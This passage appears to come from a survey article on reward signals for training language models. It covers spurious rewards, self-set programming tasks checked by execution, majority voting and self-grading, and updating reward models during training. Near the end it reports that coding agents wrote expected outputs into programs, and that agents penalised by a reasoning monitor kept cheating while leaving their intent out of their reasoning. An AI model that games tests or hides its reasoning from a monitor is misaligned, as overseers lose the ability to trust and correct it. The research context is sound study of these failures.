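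The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including useless rewards as controls. Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all their experiments, so some of the early improvement they found might have occurred even with random rewards.

### Tasks that a computer can check

A model can also set its own tasks without judging its own answers. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that He and colleagues describe, a language model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. For example, it might write a short program, choose an input and then have to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct output, so the system needs no human answers. A wrong prediction gets no reward, even if a thousand attempts agree on it.

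R-Zero also generates new problems by having one model set them for another, but it rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority answer, without an external check that the answer is correct. Such checks are possible outside programming too. For example, a proposed solution to an integral is easy to test numerically at a few points.

Running the code shows whether an answer is correct, but doesn't measure whether the problem was worth solving. Tests can also have gaps, and the survey reports that coding agents sometimes write the expected outputs directly into their programs.

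### Comparison with nested evolution

| Method | What varies | What selects or shapes it | When the judge changes | Anchor | Cost of an update | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested evolution | Fitness function, reward or learning rule | Results of inner runs | At each outer step | Outer score, if it measures real success | At least one inner run per candidate | Lucky or short-sighted choices |
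| Reward model | The judge's weights | Fit to human choices | When people label new answers | Human comparisons | New labels and retraining | Score rises as quality falls |
| Self-grading | The model that answers and grades | Its own grades | At every training step | None, unless people add labels | One grading per answer | Grades stop tracking correctness |
| Majority voting | The answer that counts as right | Agreement among answers | At every training step | None | Little beyond the answers already sampled | One answer to everything |
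| Confidence | The model's probabilities | Its own certainty | At every training step | None | Almost nothing | Short or repetitive text |
| Self-set tasks with execution | Tasks and solutions | Results of running code | Never, though the tasks change | Program execution | Running a program | Useless tasks, gaps in tests |

The analogy between reward models and evolved rewards fails because they are chosen differently. Developers use gradient descent to fit a reward model to people's choices between existing answers. Nested evolution would train a thousand language models, each with a different reward model, and keep the reward model that produced the best one. Nobody does this, and it would take an enormous amount of compute. DeepMind's gradient-discovered learning rule is closer to nested evolution because its search traced the rule's effects through the agents' learning.

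Fitting a judge to labels takes far less compute, but it relies on agreement with a known measure, the shortcut that failed in Sipper and colleagues' mazes. A judge can agree well with people about existing answers and still be a poor guide for training, as with the reasoning reward models that did better in validation but worse in training. Training a language model with each of a few reward models and comparing the results would test this directly, without a full outer search.

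Voting and confidence are even further from nested evolution because no judges compete. The judge and the learner share the same weights, and each update makes the learner's present habits look more correct. Players in Watson and Pollack's number games only drifted, but here the training signal pushes the model towards agreement with itself, so more computation brings the collapse closer.

### Updating the judge along with the model

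Wang and colleagues make a strong case for updating evaluators during training. A fixed reward model learns from old answers, while the language model keeps producing new kinds of answers, and the reward model's mistakes on these are the ones training will exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold score rises by

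$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one reward model to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to 100. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which can't hold forever. But the estimate agrees with the later finding that each round of retraining helps less than the last.

The survey also warns that the judge and the model can adapt to each other's blind spots. In one study it describes, a monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents and caught cheating that their actions alone did not reveal. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, the agents kept cheating but learned to avoid detection by leaving their intentions out of the reasoning.

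Wang and colleagues conclude that such loops need either outside human preferences or a contest in which the judge trains against the model's latest exploits. The contest requires less human labour, since APO, one such system, does not need fresh labels at every step. But a judge can learn to reject the model's current answers without learning which answers are good, as EURISKO's circles of fleets and the Red Queen code reviewers both suggest. Anchored replacement would also test each new reward model on new human comparisons of the model's latest answers, and keep the old reward model unless the new one predicted those comparisons better.
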